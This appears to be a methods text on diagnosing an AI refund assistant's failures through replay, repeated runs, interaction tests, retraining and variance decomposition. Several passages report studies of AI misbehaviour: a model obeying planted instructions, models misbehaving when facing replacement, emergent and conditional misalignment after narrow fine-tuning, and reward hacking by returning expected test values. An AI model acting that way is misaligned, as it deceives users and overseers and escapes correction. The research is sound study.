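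*The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that fixing the seed of the random number generator controls the random draw, but controlling the rounding requires software whose results don't depend on the batch. Customers of hosted models can rarely choose the software and may have no access to the seed, as Tonneau and colleagues found with GPT-5.2. Shah's replay tool, Causal Agent Replay, therefore reports how often the replayed actions match the recorded ones.

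Setting the temperature to 0 to reduce noise can change the failure rate, and temperature is one of the factors under investigation. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents (language models that use tools over many steps) ten times each on 500 software problems. An agent built on the model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of them at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature 0. Another model, Devstral-2, scored about the same at its usual temperature and at 0. Temperature 0 also didn't make the scores steadier from run to run. In one pair of runs at that setting, the text was identical for 93 tokens, then one run continued with "Let me search" and ended in broken code, while the other continued with "Let me check" and ended in a working repair.

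Imperfect replay is a modest problem for measuring a failure rate, because the rate averages over rounding differences just as it averages over the random draw, provided that all eight combinations run on similar hardware under similar load. It is a much bigger problem for working out what one particular failed run would have done under another prompt.

### How much identical runs differ

Scores on large benchmarks are fairly steady. *Jais 3* (2026), which covers a family of Arabic-centred models, reports three runs of each benchmark that differed only in seed. Almost 90% of the results varied by less than 1 point. The least steady benchmark had 100 questions and an average standard deviation of 3.1 points. Bjarnason and colleagues found gaps of 2.2 to 6.0 points between the best and worst of ten runs.

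Rates based on fewer cases vary more between runs. In *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a small Qwen model negotiated on a user's behalf and succeeded in 30%, 30% and 29% of cases under three seeds. It obeyed a planted instruction in 57%, 46% and 47% of cases. An investigator is more likely to be studying a failure like this than the success rate. If someone had rewritten the prompt between the first and second runs, the 11-point drop would have looked like an improvement due to the new prompt.

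These figures all come from fixed checkpoints. Retraining with another seed can add further variation, which *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) puts at roughly twice the sampling error of a 1,000-question test.

The investigator also can't learn much about a single task from a steady average. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra worked through the same 50 computer tasks five times and scored 90.8% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. It fully completed 42 tasks in all five runs and six in none, so only two varied. DeepSWE-preview was far less consistent. In one set-up, it solved 52.9% of the problems at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% every time, so its results varied on more than a third of them. If a complaint gives consistent results in a first batch of runs, the investigator will probably learn more by testing other complaints than by running the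 same one a thousand times.

### Testing for interaction

To test whether temperature and prompt interact, the investigator subtracts the effect of temperature under one prompt from its effect under the other. With the new checkpoint, the higher temperature adds 6 points to the failure rate under the old prompt and 18 under the new one, so the interaction is 12 points. The average effect of temperature across the two prompts is also 12 points, but this is a coincidence.

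With 100 runs per combination, the average effect has a margin of error of 8 percentage points and the interaction has a margin of 16. Both are calculated from the same four failure rates, but the average effect has a smaller margin because averaging divides the combined error by two. The investigator would have good evidence that temperature matters but no firm evidence that its effect depends on the prompt.

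The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real effect. In this example it is about 83% for the average effect and 31% for the interaction. Reaching 80% power would take about 370 runs per combination for the interaction and about 90 for the average effect. An interaction half as large as the average effect would need 16 times as many runs as the average effect does.

Wahlsten (1990), in *Insensitivity of the analysis of variance to heredity-environment interaction*, criticised researchers in human behaviour genetics for treating an interaction that wasn't significant at the usual 5% level as proof that heredity and environment act additively. He compared several simple models in which the two interact and showed that the analysis of variance often fails to detect the interaction. An investigator can miss an interaction by testing too narrow a range of conditions, as Lewontin had argued,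 or by doing too few runs, even over a wide range.

She should therefore report the size of the interaction with its margin. "12 points, give or take 16" shows that there could be no interaction or a very large one, whereas "no significant interaction" sounds like evidence that there is none. The interaction between the new prompt and the new checkpoint is still large enough to detect, because it is 36 points at the old temperature and 100 runs per combination would measure it to within 12 points.

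### Percentage points or odds

Suppose a new prompt raises the failure rate from 10% to 25% with one checkpoint and from 50% to 75% with another. The increases are 15 and 25 percentage points, but the prompt triples the odds of failure in both cases, so there is no interaction between prompt and checkpoint in log-odds.

The effect of temperature in the refund table is partly like this:

| Background | Old temperature | Higher temperature | Points added | Odds multiplied by |
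|---|---|---|---|---|
| New checkpoint, old prompt | 8% | 14% | 6 | 1.9 |
| New checkpoint, new prompt | 44% | 62% | 18 | 2.1 |
| Old checkpoint, either prompt | 2% | 2% | 0 | 1.0 |

With the new checkpoint, raising the temperature adds three times as many percentage points to the failure rate under the new prompt as under the old one, but it roughly doubles the odds of failure under both. The interaction between temperature and prompt almost disappears when failure is measured in log-odds, while the interaction between temperature and checkpoint remains.

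The interaction between prompt and checkpoint also remains when effects are measured in odds. At the old temperature, the new prompt multiplies the odds of failure by about 9 with the new checkpoint. The same increase in odds would raise the old checkpoint's failure rate from 2% to nearly 16%, but it stays at 2%. No rescaling can remove this interaction, because the prompt changes the failure rate with one checkpoint and not with the other. Rescaling also can't remove an interaction when a factor raises the failure rate under some settings of the other factors and lowers it under others.

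Järviniemi and colleagues prefer odds because a rise from 1% to 5% seems to them much more significant than one from 50% to 54%. For a retailer that loses money on every wrong refund, both rises mean four more wrong refunds per hundred complaints. Wahlsten warns that transforming data to reduce an interaction drastically changes the causal model and may hide a useful relationship. The investigator should choose the scale that fits the question, and here management wants to divide a rise of 60 percentage points.

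### Scenarios chosen because they failed

Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no unsanctioned behaviour in the first versions of their tests, so they modified the tests until some appeared. They warn that this can lead to circular analysis. Suppose a researcher starts with a scenario in which a model faces replacement, and rewrites it until the model misbehaves. She then removes the threat of replacement, sees less misbehaviour, and concludes that the model was trying to preserve itself. But the misbehaviour might well have dropped no matter what she had removed.

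Chance is part of the reason. Suppose the refund investigator tries 40 wordings of a complaint, with 20 runs each, and the true failure rate is 10% for every wording. The worst wording will probably fail at least 5 times. If she then deletes a harmless sentence from the system prompt and runs the worst wording 20 more times, she can expect about 2 failures. The failure rate seems to have fallen from at least 25% to about 10%, although deleting the sentence had no effect. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of a result picked for being extreme to be less extreme when measured again. To avoid it, she can rerun the chosen wording with the sentence in place and use only the new runs for the comparison.

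Fresh runs don't help if she has found a wording that does fail more often, but only in combination with the exact prompt she used during the search. Removing almost anything from that prompt could then lower the rate. Järviniemi and colleagues dealt with this by testing their modifications on randomly drawn combinations of factors and randomly chosen models, aiming for changes that raised the average rate. They accept that their scenarios are still designed to provoke bad behaviour, and that the results may not carry over to ordinary use.

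An investigator can run into the same problem without searching, because people bring her complaints that the model handled badly. The refund complaint reached her after a failure under the new settings, so the model probably fails on it unusually often under those settings. The 62% failure rate may be accurate for this complaint while the 60-point rise overstates what happened to the average customer. She can check by running a random sample of complaints from the log, including ones that caused no trouble, under the same eight combinations.

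### Judges that make mistakes

When a language model does the scoring, variation in its judgments affects the measured failure rate. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 runs of one configuration on the same 95 tasks, with scores from 57.9% to 76.8%. The agent's behaviour varied between runs, and so did the marking, because the scoring system wrote new criteria for each task every time. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) measures the judge's variation separately by having it mark the same recorded transcripts three times. The standard deviations were 0.95 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.79 for Kimi 2.6, about as large as the 1.21 and 0.70 points from running the two models again.

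The developers of Jais 3 had their judges always pick the most probable token, which removes sampling noise from the judging. A judge can still be consistently wrong. Suppose it misses 10% of the unauthorised refunds and raises a false alarm in 5% of the other runs. A true rate of 2% would then be measured as 6.7% and a true rate of 62% as 57.7%, so the measured rise would be 51 points instead of 60. More runs would make these measurements more precise but would not correct the judge's bias.

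The judge's errors are a bigger problem if they depend on the settings. For example, the new prompt might make the assistant write "I've sorted this out for you", and the judge might mistake this for a refund in a tenth of the runs where the assistant paid nothing. With the old checkpoint, the measured failure rate under the new prompt would then be about 12% instead of 2%, and the prompt would appear to raise the failure rate on its own. Shah advises using rules rather than judges to score any result that someone has to rely on, and for refunds a payment log makes that possible. If a judge is necessary, a person who doesn't know the settings should read a sample of transcripts from every combination to check whether the judge makes more mistakes in some than in others.

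## Changing the training: swapped data, repeated runs and data attribution

An investigator can change the prompt or the temperature in a minute, but to change the training she needs the data, the starting model, people who can run the training again and money for the computers. Usually only the vendor has all of these. The work is slow even on a small scale. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two open models with 7 and 11 billion weights. Each run took 5 days for the smaller model and 10 for the larger on four graphics processors, even with LoRA, which reduces computation by training a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. They ruled out repeating the pretraining on different text as "costly and unrealistic".

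Training involves many choices, so a new checkpoint can differ from the old one in its pretraining text, its fine-tuning data, the order of its training stages and its training seed. The seed is a number that fixes the random choices during a training run, such as the order in which the model sees the examples.

### What each change to the training can reveal

The methods below run roughly from cheapest to most expensive. A base model is a model after pretraining and before fine-tuning.

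| Method | What the investigator can learn | New training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Compare two released checkpoints | Whether one fails more often, but not which part of the training is responsible | None |
| Estimate the effect of removing data | Which training examples to look at first | None or several, depending on the method |
| Repeat a run with new seeds | How much the failure rate varies by chance between runs | One per extra seed |
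| Remove or replace a dataset and retrain | What that dataset does, given the rest of the training | At least one, and preferably several with the dataset and several without |
| Swap datasets between base models | Whether the behaviour follows the base model, the data or a particular combination | Four combinations, each with several seeds |

The refund investigator used the easiest method, restoring the old checkpoint, and found that it removes all 60 points. That result is enough for a retailer deciding which checkpoint to run. But the vendor has to decide what to repair, and it can't tell from this comparison whether the problem was caused by the fine-tuning that rewarded obedience or by something else that changed between the two versions.

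To find out whether the suspect data caused the failure, the vendor could retrain without it. As with the prompt, this requires a reference setting. Leaving the data out also gives the new model less training, so it may be better to substitute other data. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) did this in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They had fine-tuned small models on ordinary questions and answers and found them more willing to help with harmful requests. They then kept the questions but replaced the human-written answers with ones written by the base model, a small Llama. The model fine-tuned on its own answers was much less harmful than the one fine-tuned on the human answers, so most of the damage came from the new content and little from the process of fine-tuning.

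### How much a repeated run can differ

Suppose the vendor retrains without the obedience data, and the failure rate under the new prompt and the higher temperature falls from 62% to 50%. Removing the data may have caused the drop, but two training runs on the same data would also have given somewhat different rates.

Let s be the standard deviation of the failure rate between seeds, k the number of seeds, n the number of outputs sampled from each model and p the average failure rate. The standard error of the measured average, which is its typical distance from the average over all possible seeds, is

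√(s² / k + p(1 − p) / (kn))

If s is 10 points and the vendor trains with three seeds, the standard error is 6.4 points with 100 outputs per model and 5.8 points with 1,000. Sampling more outputs can't bring it below 5.8, because extra outputs shrink only the second term. Halving that minimum would take twelve training runs. If the vendor compares three runs that include the obedience data with three that don't, the standard error of the difference is 8.2 points, so a 12-point drop is weak evidence that the data contributed to the failure.

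Three runs also give a poor estimate of s. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* describes a 35-billion-weight model that its developers fine-tuned three times, changing only the seed. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.4 points, but the 95% interval for that figure ran from 2.3 to 27.7. The variation between seeds was also larger than the effect of any change they tested in the data or the training recipe. However, the model reasoned in Greek, as intended, with all three seeds.

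Fraser and colleagues trained every combination of model and dataset with five seeds and tested the resulting models on 440 harmful requests. In the most extreme case, the model fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. They sampled at a temperature of 0.7, so random sampling contributed to the gap. On average, the Llama models were more harmful at this temperature than at 0, but the ranges overlapped so much that a researcher with only one trained model could have concluded otherwise. The higher temperature made no discernible difference to the Mistral models.

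Whether the investigator needs several training seeds depends on the claim she wants to make. The retailer deployed one checkpoint, and she can measure how often it fails without knowing how models trained with other seeds would have behaved. The vendor needs several seeds to claim that the obedience data causes unauthorised refunds, because that is a claim about what such data does to models in general.

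### Swapping datasets between two base models

Itzhak and colleagues investigated where language models get their cognitive biases, systematic errors of judgment like those psychologists find in people. In anchoring, for example, an irrelevant number shifts an estimate towards it. To test for anchoring, they asked a model what share of a company's equipment to allocate to some purpose, with and without first asking whether the share would be more than 74%. They measured 32 biases this way, each on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias and a negative score means the opposite of the human tendency.

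Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two datasets for teaching models to follow instructions, a method they call cross-tuning. OLMo's developers had used Tulu-2, which consists of conversations. T5's developers had used Flan, which covers over 1,000 language tasks as single questions and answers. They trained each combination with three seeds, which gave twelve models. If biases come from the instruction data, models that share a dataset should have similar biases, and if they come from pretraining, models that share a base should.

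To compare whole patterns of bias, they treated a model's 32 scores as a point in a space with 32 dimensions. They then divided the models into two groups, by base model or by dataset, and calculated how well each division fitted. One of their three standard measures of fit was the silhouette score. For a single model it is

(b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

where a is the model's average distance from the others in its own group and b is its average distance from those in the other group. The score for a division is the average over all models. A score near 1 means two tight groups far apart, and a score near 0 means that the groups overlap.

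Grouping the models by base model scored 0.104, compared with 0.028 for grouping by dataset and 0.014 for grouping at random. Only the base-model score was statistically significant. In a more detailed comparison, with a separate score for each scenario in the tests, grouping by base model again fitted better than grouping by dataset (0.066 against 0.034), and both scores were significant. An algorithm that sorted the models without knowing their origins also divided them by base model, with two exceptions.

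Averages over the three seeds for three of the biases show what lies behind these scores:

| Bias | OLMo with Tulu-2 | OLMo with Flan | T5 with Tulu-2 | T5 with Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect (the wording of a choice changes the decision) | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Belief bias (judging a valid argument by how believable it is) | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Negativity bias (giving more weight to bad news) | −0.20 | 0.28 | −0.19 | 0.09 |

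The framing effect and belief bias change a lot with the base model but barely with the dataset. Negativity bias appears to follow the dataset, but it varied so much between seeds that this could be chance. For OLMo finetuned on Tulu-2, the three seeds gave negativity bias scores of −0.03, −0.68 and 0.10. The same three models scored 45% or 46% on a standard knowledge test, so behaviour can vary between seeds even when ability scores are stable.

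Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of the biases. The evidence favours that conclusion for these two base models and these two datasets, but it doesn't show what share of the bias comes from pretraining. The silhouette scores of 0.104 and 0.028 can't be added to conclude that pretraining is responsible for 79% of the bias, because a silhouette score measures how well a label sorts the models. The distances between models give a better idea of the size of the effect. Two models with the same base were on average 1.18 apart, and two with different bases 1.33, so sharing a base model brought them only about 11% closer.

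The result also depends on the choice of models and datasets. OLMo and T5 differ in size and architecture as well as in their pretraining text, and any of these differences could explain why models with the same base resemble each other. Both datasets are general-purpose collections of instructions, and neither was designed to create or remove a bias. A dataset designed to change behaviour might influence it more than the base model does, just as a wider range of environments can raise the environment's share of the variation in Lewontin's examples.

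The retrained models only approximate the released ones. Averaged over seeds, their bias scores correlated at 0.49 with those of the released OLMo model and at 0.59 with those of the released T5 model. Itzhak and colleagues had used LoRA and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000 to save money.

As a check, they applied the same analysis to six models that other researchers had already made by fully fine-tuning Llama2-7B or Mistral-7B on Tulu-2 or on ShareGPT, another set of conversations. Grouping by base model scored 0.096 and grouping by dataset scored 0.014. The base models are the same size, so size can't explain the difference here. The check agrees with the main result but adds little support, because there are only ten ways to split six models into two groups of three, and any given split has a one in ten chance of scoring best by luck.

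### Fine-tuned behaviour that only some prompts bring out

The refund table shows a large interaction between checkpoint and prompt, and researchers have deliberately produced similar interactions. They built on the discovery of emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code without warning the user, starts to behave badly in general. For example, it may praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice.

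Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code that the user had requested for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. They trained seven models with different seeds, and seven more on secure code for comparison. They asked every model eight open questions unrelated to code, 100 times each, and used other models to judge the answers. In half of the tests, they wrapped the question in a note that it was for a class.

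| Fine-tuning data | Plain question | Question wrapped in a note about a class |
|---|---|---|
| Secure code | close to 0% misaligned | close to 0% misaligned |
| Insecure code for teaching | close to 0% misaligned | 7.1% misaligned |

The note had almost no effect after one kind of fine-tuning but led to misaligned answers after the other, the same pattern as in the refund table. The base model also mattered, since the rate of misaligned answers with the note was only 0.3% when Dubiński and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o.

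The interaction between training data and prompt can be much larger. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations, with at least three seeds per mixture. Without a system prompt, models trained on mixtures with up to 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time. When a system prompt asked for the answer as Python code, the rate rose to 22.3% for a mixture with 20% insecure code and 25.0% for one with 90%.

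The cue doesn't have to be technical. After training on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 8.7% of messages from a user bored on a fishing trip and to none from a user bored on a road trip.

The order of training also seems to matter. When Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless conversations, the rate under the Python prompt fell to 0.41%. This result is only loosely comparable with those from the mixtures, because the amounts of data differed, but it suggests that an investigator needs to know the order of the training stages as well as their content.

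Some prompts also bring out a behaviour more than others. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) used a language model to rate how much room each test prompt left for a bad answer. After narrow fine-tuning, prompts with higher ratings generally produced more misaligned answers in two model families.

These experiments use training data that nobody would deliberately choose for a product, but they show how an investigator could wrongly clear the training of blame. If she tests a new checkpoint only with plain prompts and finds no failures, she may blame the deployment prompt entirely, although the same prompt would have been harmless with other training. A vendor testing a model before release would have to guess the cue, but the investigator already has a prompt that produced a failure and can run it on the old checkpoint.

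### Changing the prompt used in training

A prompt can also be part of the training. Fine-tuning examples usually pair a request with a response, and rewriting the request can change what a model learns from the response. In a technique called inoculation prompting, trainers add an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, train on the same responses, and remove the instruction when the model goes into use.

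In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. The resulting model used both Spanish and capitals. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example, the resulting model answered new questions in English, still often in capitals. Their explanation is that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training has less reason to change the model's general behaviour.

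The technique also works on more serious behaviour. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen model on answers to programming problems that cheated by returning the one value the visible test expected. This is reward hacking, or scoring well without doing the task. Averaged over five seeds, models trained with an instruction to cheat later cheated less and solved more problems correctly than models trained on the same answers without it. The instruction's wording can matter a great deal. In an experiment on flattery, one instruction told the model to behave as if the user's solution was correct, and replacing the word "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective.

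The best-known result comes from Anthropic. According to Dubiński and colleagues, MacDiarmid and others reported in 2025 that a model that learned to reward hack during reinforcement learning also became misaligned in other ways. In reinforcement learning, training reinforces the model's own attempts that score well. Changing the training prompt to say that such hacks were acceptable reduced the broader misalignment by 75 to 90%. MacDiarmid's team also tried to repair the model with further safety training on chat-like prompts. Misaligned behaviour disappeared in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in tests where the model carried out tasks with tools.

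Later work suggests that a model trained with inoculation often still learns the behaviour but ties it to the prompt. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that two Qwen models cheated almost 100% of the time with the training instruction and hardly ever without it. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that even a fixed prompt unrelated to the behaviour can keep a learned trait from appearing when that prompt is absent. That would explain only part of the effect, because Wichers and colleagues found that unrelated instructions worked much worse than relevant ones.

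A behaviour tied to the training prompt may return under a similar prompt. Dubiński and colleagues trained ten copies of GPT-4.1, with different seeds, on data that included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography. The system prompt during training was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without a system prompt, four of the ten never gave their name as Hitler and three did so in at most 1% of answers, compared with an average of 31% for models trained without that prompt. With the training prompt, the rate was close to 100%. Even an instruction never to adopt an unexpected character brought the persona back at a substantial rate.

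The results depended heavily on the seed. Under the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", some of the models never claimed to be Hitler and others did so in 90% of their answers. Each model gave 1,000 answers, so random sampling can explain very little of this range. Dubiński and colleagues left one of the ten models out of the analysis because the inoculation had failed to suppress the persona, so the reported rates cover only models in which it succeeded. A different inoculation prompt worked for every seed, and only prompts very close to it brought the persona back.

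They suggest several reasons why inoculation might work better in Anthropic's setting, one being that a model in reinforcement learning trains on its own outputs. When Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, the training prompt later produced misaligned answers 11.6% of the time if GPT-4.1 had written the training answers and 21.6% if another model had. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites evidence that inoculation gives only partial protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning. It also notes that Anthropic's risk reports describe using inoculation on Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, so an investigator could come across it in a commercial model.

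Some combinations of training choices show no measurable interaction. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* applied inoculation prompting to three base models of 6.9 billion weights, two with pretraining meant to make them better behaved and one without. A strong inoculation prompt reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 6.6–7.3% to 0.2–0.3% across the three models. The researchers avoided the mistake that Wahlsten criticised by using an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a difference larger than a stated size. The effects of inoculation matched to within 3 percentage points. That is a wide margin when the whole effect is about 7 points, although the measured rates were much closer than that.

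### Estimating the effect of data without retraining

A vendor that suspects its training data but doesn't know which examples to remove can use training-data attribution, which covers methods that score training examples by their effect on a given output. The direct test is to remove one example, retrain and compare the outputs. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains that this usually requires too much computation, so researchers estimate what would happen if the example counted slightly more or less in training.

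Influence functions are the classic way to do this. Let f be a measure of the failure, for example the probability that the model gives to the refund request in its reply. For a model trained on n examples, removing example z changes f by approximately

(1/n) × ∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

∇L(z) describes how the model's error on example z would change with each weight, and ∇f does the same for the failure. H describes the curvature of the total training error, which reflects how strongly the rest of the data limits how far the weights would move. An example gets a high score if removing it would shift the weights in a direction that makes the failure more likely. The vendor would look for examples with strongly negative scores, because removing them would make the failure less likely.

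The derivation of influence functions assumes that training has reached the lowest point of a bowl-shaped error surface and that the change in the data is small. Large neural networks don't meet the first condition. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) summarises research showing that the scores can therefore measure something other than the effect of retraining without the example. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) partly defends influence functions by deriving them without assuming a bowl shape. It does this by following how a small change in the data would carry through the steps of training.

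The vendor is also more likely to want to know the effect of a whole dataset than of one example. Adding up the individual scores assumes that the examples don't interact. If two conversations train the same behavior, removing only one may change nothing, while removing both may stop the refunds.

Data Shapley scores each piece of training data by averaging what it adds to different subsets of the other pieces. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) lists it among the main families of attribution methods. An exact calculation requires training a model on every subset. For ten datasets that means 1,024 runs, which would take about 14 years on one machine at the 5 days that each OLMo run took. In practice, researchers estimate the averages from a sample of subsets.

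Most attribution methods start from one finished model and ignore the seed. The same example could score high in one run and low in another. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) notes that some researchers now treat the scores as random quantities. The TRAK method reduces the problem by averaging over several models. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) trained each of these models on a random half of the data.

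Mlodozeniec and colleagues try to predict how a dataset affects the whole distribution of outputs over repeated training runs. An example can change that distribution a lot without changing its average. Suppose that when the training data includes a certain set of conversations, half of all runs produce an assistant that never issues unauthorised refunds and half produce one that does so 60% of the time. Without those conversations, every run produces an assistant that does so 30% of the time. The average is 30% in both cases, so a method that measures only the average would attribute no influence to the conversations, even though including them gives a vendor that trains only once an equal chance of getting a safe assistant or a dangerous one.

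Reinforcement learning makes attribution harder still, because the model generates its own training data. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* points out that changing one training event can change later data. If the vendor's model was rewarded for an improper refund early in training, it may have tried more refunds and received more rewards. The training log contains only the conversations that followed from that first reward. To find out what the model would have learned without it, the vendor would have to withhold the reward, let the model generate new conversations from that point on, and repeat this with several seeds.

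## Dividing the variation across conditions

An investigator with a full response table can estimate how much of its variation is associated with each factor. The usual tool is the analysis of variance. *Analysis of variance* (Gelman, 2006) describes it as a breakdown of data into an overall average, main effects, possible interactions and an error term. A main effect is the effect of one factor averaged over the settings of the others. The refund table has three main effects, for the checkpoint (T), the prompt (P) and the temperature (S), and four interactions, one for each pair of factors and one for all three together.

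### The refund table in parts

The investigator first has to say how common each combination is. If all eight are equally common, the failure rates average 17%. Their variance, the average squared distance from 17%, is 468 squared percentage points, and their standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is 21.6 percentage points.

The four failure rates average 32% with the new checkpoint and 2% with the old one. Each average is 15 points from the overall average of 17%, so the checkpoint's part of the variance is 15², or 225. The same calculation gives 10.5² = 110.25 for the prompt (27.5% against 6.5%) and 3² = 9 for the temperature (20% against 14%). These three parts add up to 344.25, and the other 123.75 comes from combinations of the three factors.

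To find the joint part of the checkpoint and the prompt, the investigator calculates the failure rates expected if their effects were additive. Averaged over the two temperatures, the new checkpoint with the new prompt would then fail 17 + 15 + 10.5 = 42.5% of the time, but it actually fails 53% of the time, 10.5 points more. The other three pairings also differ from their additive predictions by 10.5 points, so the joint part is 10.5² = 110.25.

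| Part | Squared points | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint (T) | 225 | 48% |
| Prompt (P) | 110.25 | 24% |
| Temperature (S) | 9 | 2% |
| T and P jointly | 110.25 | 24% |
| T and S jointly | 9 | 2% |
| P and S jointly | 2.25 | 0.5% |
| All three jointly | 2.25 | 0.5% |

The new prompt adds an average of 42 points with the new checkpoint and none with the old. The analysis of variance divides this into an average effect of 21 points and an interaction that raises or lowers that effect by 21 points, depending on the checkpoint. Because the two are the same size, the prompt's own share of the variation equals its joint share with the checkpoint. The prompt's 24% is therefore based on an average effect that occurs with neither checkpoint.

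### Sobol indices and Shapley effects

Engineers use global sensitivity analysis for the same problem in computer simulations, where they want to know which uncertain input makes the output uncertain. According to *Shapley effect estimation in reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2022), the decomposition of the output's variance is unique when the inputs vary independently, but the number of parts grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Three inputs give seven parts and twelve give 4,095. Researchers therefore usually report two numbers per input, called Sobol indices.

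A factor's first-order index is the share of the variance it accounts for alone. Its total index adds the shares from every interaction that includes the factor. For the checkpoint, the total is 225 + 110.25 + 9 + 2.25 = 346.5 squared points, or 74% of the variance.

| Change | First-order index | Total index | Shapley effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint (T) | 48% | 74% | 61% |
| Prompt (P) | 24% | 48% | 36% |
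| Temperature (S) | 2% | 5% | 3% |
| Sum | 74% | 127% | 100% |

The first-order indices sum to less than 100% because they leave out the joint parts, while the total indices sum to more than 100% because they count each joint part once for every factor in it. *A simple algorithm for global sensitivity analysis with Shapley effects* (2020) presents Shapley effects as a way to avoid both problems. They divide the variance using the Shapley value, which averages over the orders in which the factors can be added. When the factors vary independently, this splits each joint part equally among the factors in it. The checkpoint gets its own 225 squared points, half of what it shares with the prompt, half of what it shares with the temperature and a third of the three-way part, for a total of 285 squared points, or 61%.

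The equal split is a convention, and it hides the interaction. A table without any interaction could produce the same 61%, 36% and 3%. *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis* argues for Shapley effects because first-order and total indices, even when used together, may fail to measure a factor's importance if the inputs interact or depend on each other. But with only three factors, an investigator can avoid choosing a summary measure by reporting all seven parts of the variation.

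A low total index can also mislead. In the system the retailer deployed, the higher temperature adds 18 points to the failure rate, yet temperature's total index is only 5%, which in a simulation study would be a reason to stop varying it. The index is low because it averages over combinations in which the higher temperature adds little or nothing.

### The random draw in single runs

The variance so far was calculated across eight failure rates, each averaged over the random draw. A single run either fails or doesn't. If the investigator picks one of the eight combinations at random and runs it once, the chance of failure is 17%, and the variance of the outcome is 0.17 × 0.83 = 0.1411, or 1,411 squared percentage points. Differences between combinations account for 468 of these (33%), and the random draw accounts for the other 943 (67%).

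When the shares are calculated against the variation in single runs, the checkpoint's first-order share drops from 48% to 16%, the prompt's from 24% to 8%, and the temperature's from 2% to 0.6%. Both sets of figures are correct, but they describe different quantities, so a reader given only a percentage can't tell which quantity it describes.

The investigator has to run each combination more than once to separate the random draw from the interactions. Gelman gives a flight simulator example with five treatments, eight airports and one measurement for each pairing. The airports account for about 73% of the variation and the treatments for about 1%. Nobody can say how much of the remaining 26% is chance and how much is interaction between treatment and airport.

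Too few runs also inflate small shares. With n runs per combination, the random draw adds on average about 118/n squared points to each of the seven parts of the refund table. With ten runs that is about 12 squared points, more than the temperature's true 9. An investigator who didn't subtract this would attribute noise to the temperature and to every combination of factors.

### When the mix of conditions changes

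Lewontin's warning that a variance share belongs to one population applies directly to the refund table. Suppose the retailer now sends 95% of its runs to the new checkpoint and keeps using both prompts and both temperatures equally often. No failure rate changes, but the shares do:

| Part | New checkpoint in 50% of runs | New checkpoint in 95% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint (T) | 48% | 8% |
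| Prompt (P) | 24% | 79% |
| Temperature (S) | 2% | 6% |
| All joint parts | 26% | 6% |

The checkpoint now hardly varies, so it can't account for much of the variation. The prompt nearly always runs with the checkpoint that responds to it, so it accounts for most of it. In a dispute, the checkpoint's vendor would prefer the right-hand column and the prompt's author the left-hand one, and each could defend their preferred figures as correctly calculated.

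Lewontin also warned that removing a source of variation can increase the total. In the original mix, the variance between conditions is 468 squared points. If the retailer adopts the new checkpoint everywhere, the remaining four failure rates (8%, 14%, 44% and 62%) have a variance of 486. If it goes back to the old checkpoint everywhere, the variance is zero. The checkpoint's first-order index of 48% is based on the average of these two outcomes. The average remaining variance is 243, which is 225, or 48%, less than 468.

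*Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty* (2018) notes that computing Sobol indices requires choosing a probability distribution for the inputs, and that the indices are useful only if they are robust to that choice. It proposes recomputing them under altered distributions. For a response table this takes seconds, because the failure rates stay the same and only their weights change.

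The shares are harder to interpret when the settings vary together. Companies often change the checkpoint and the prompt at the same time, so the two will be correlated in the logs. Suppose that, at the old temperature, 45% of runs use the old checkpoint with the old prompt, 45% use both new versions, and each mixed pairing makes up 5%. If an analyst enters the checkpoint first, it accounts for 86% of the variance in failure rates and the prompt adds only 14%. If the analyst enters the prompt first, it accounts for 81% and the checkpoint adds only 19%. Gelman explains that the order stops mattering when the data are balanced, as they are when the investigator runs every combination equally often.

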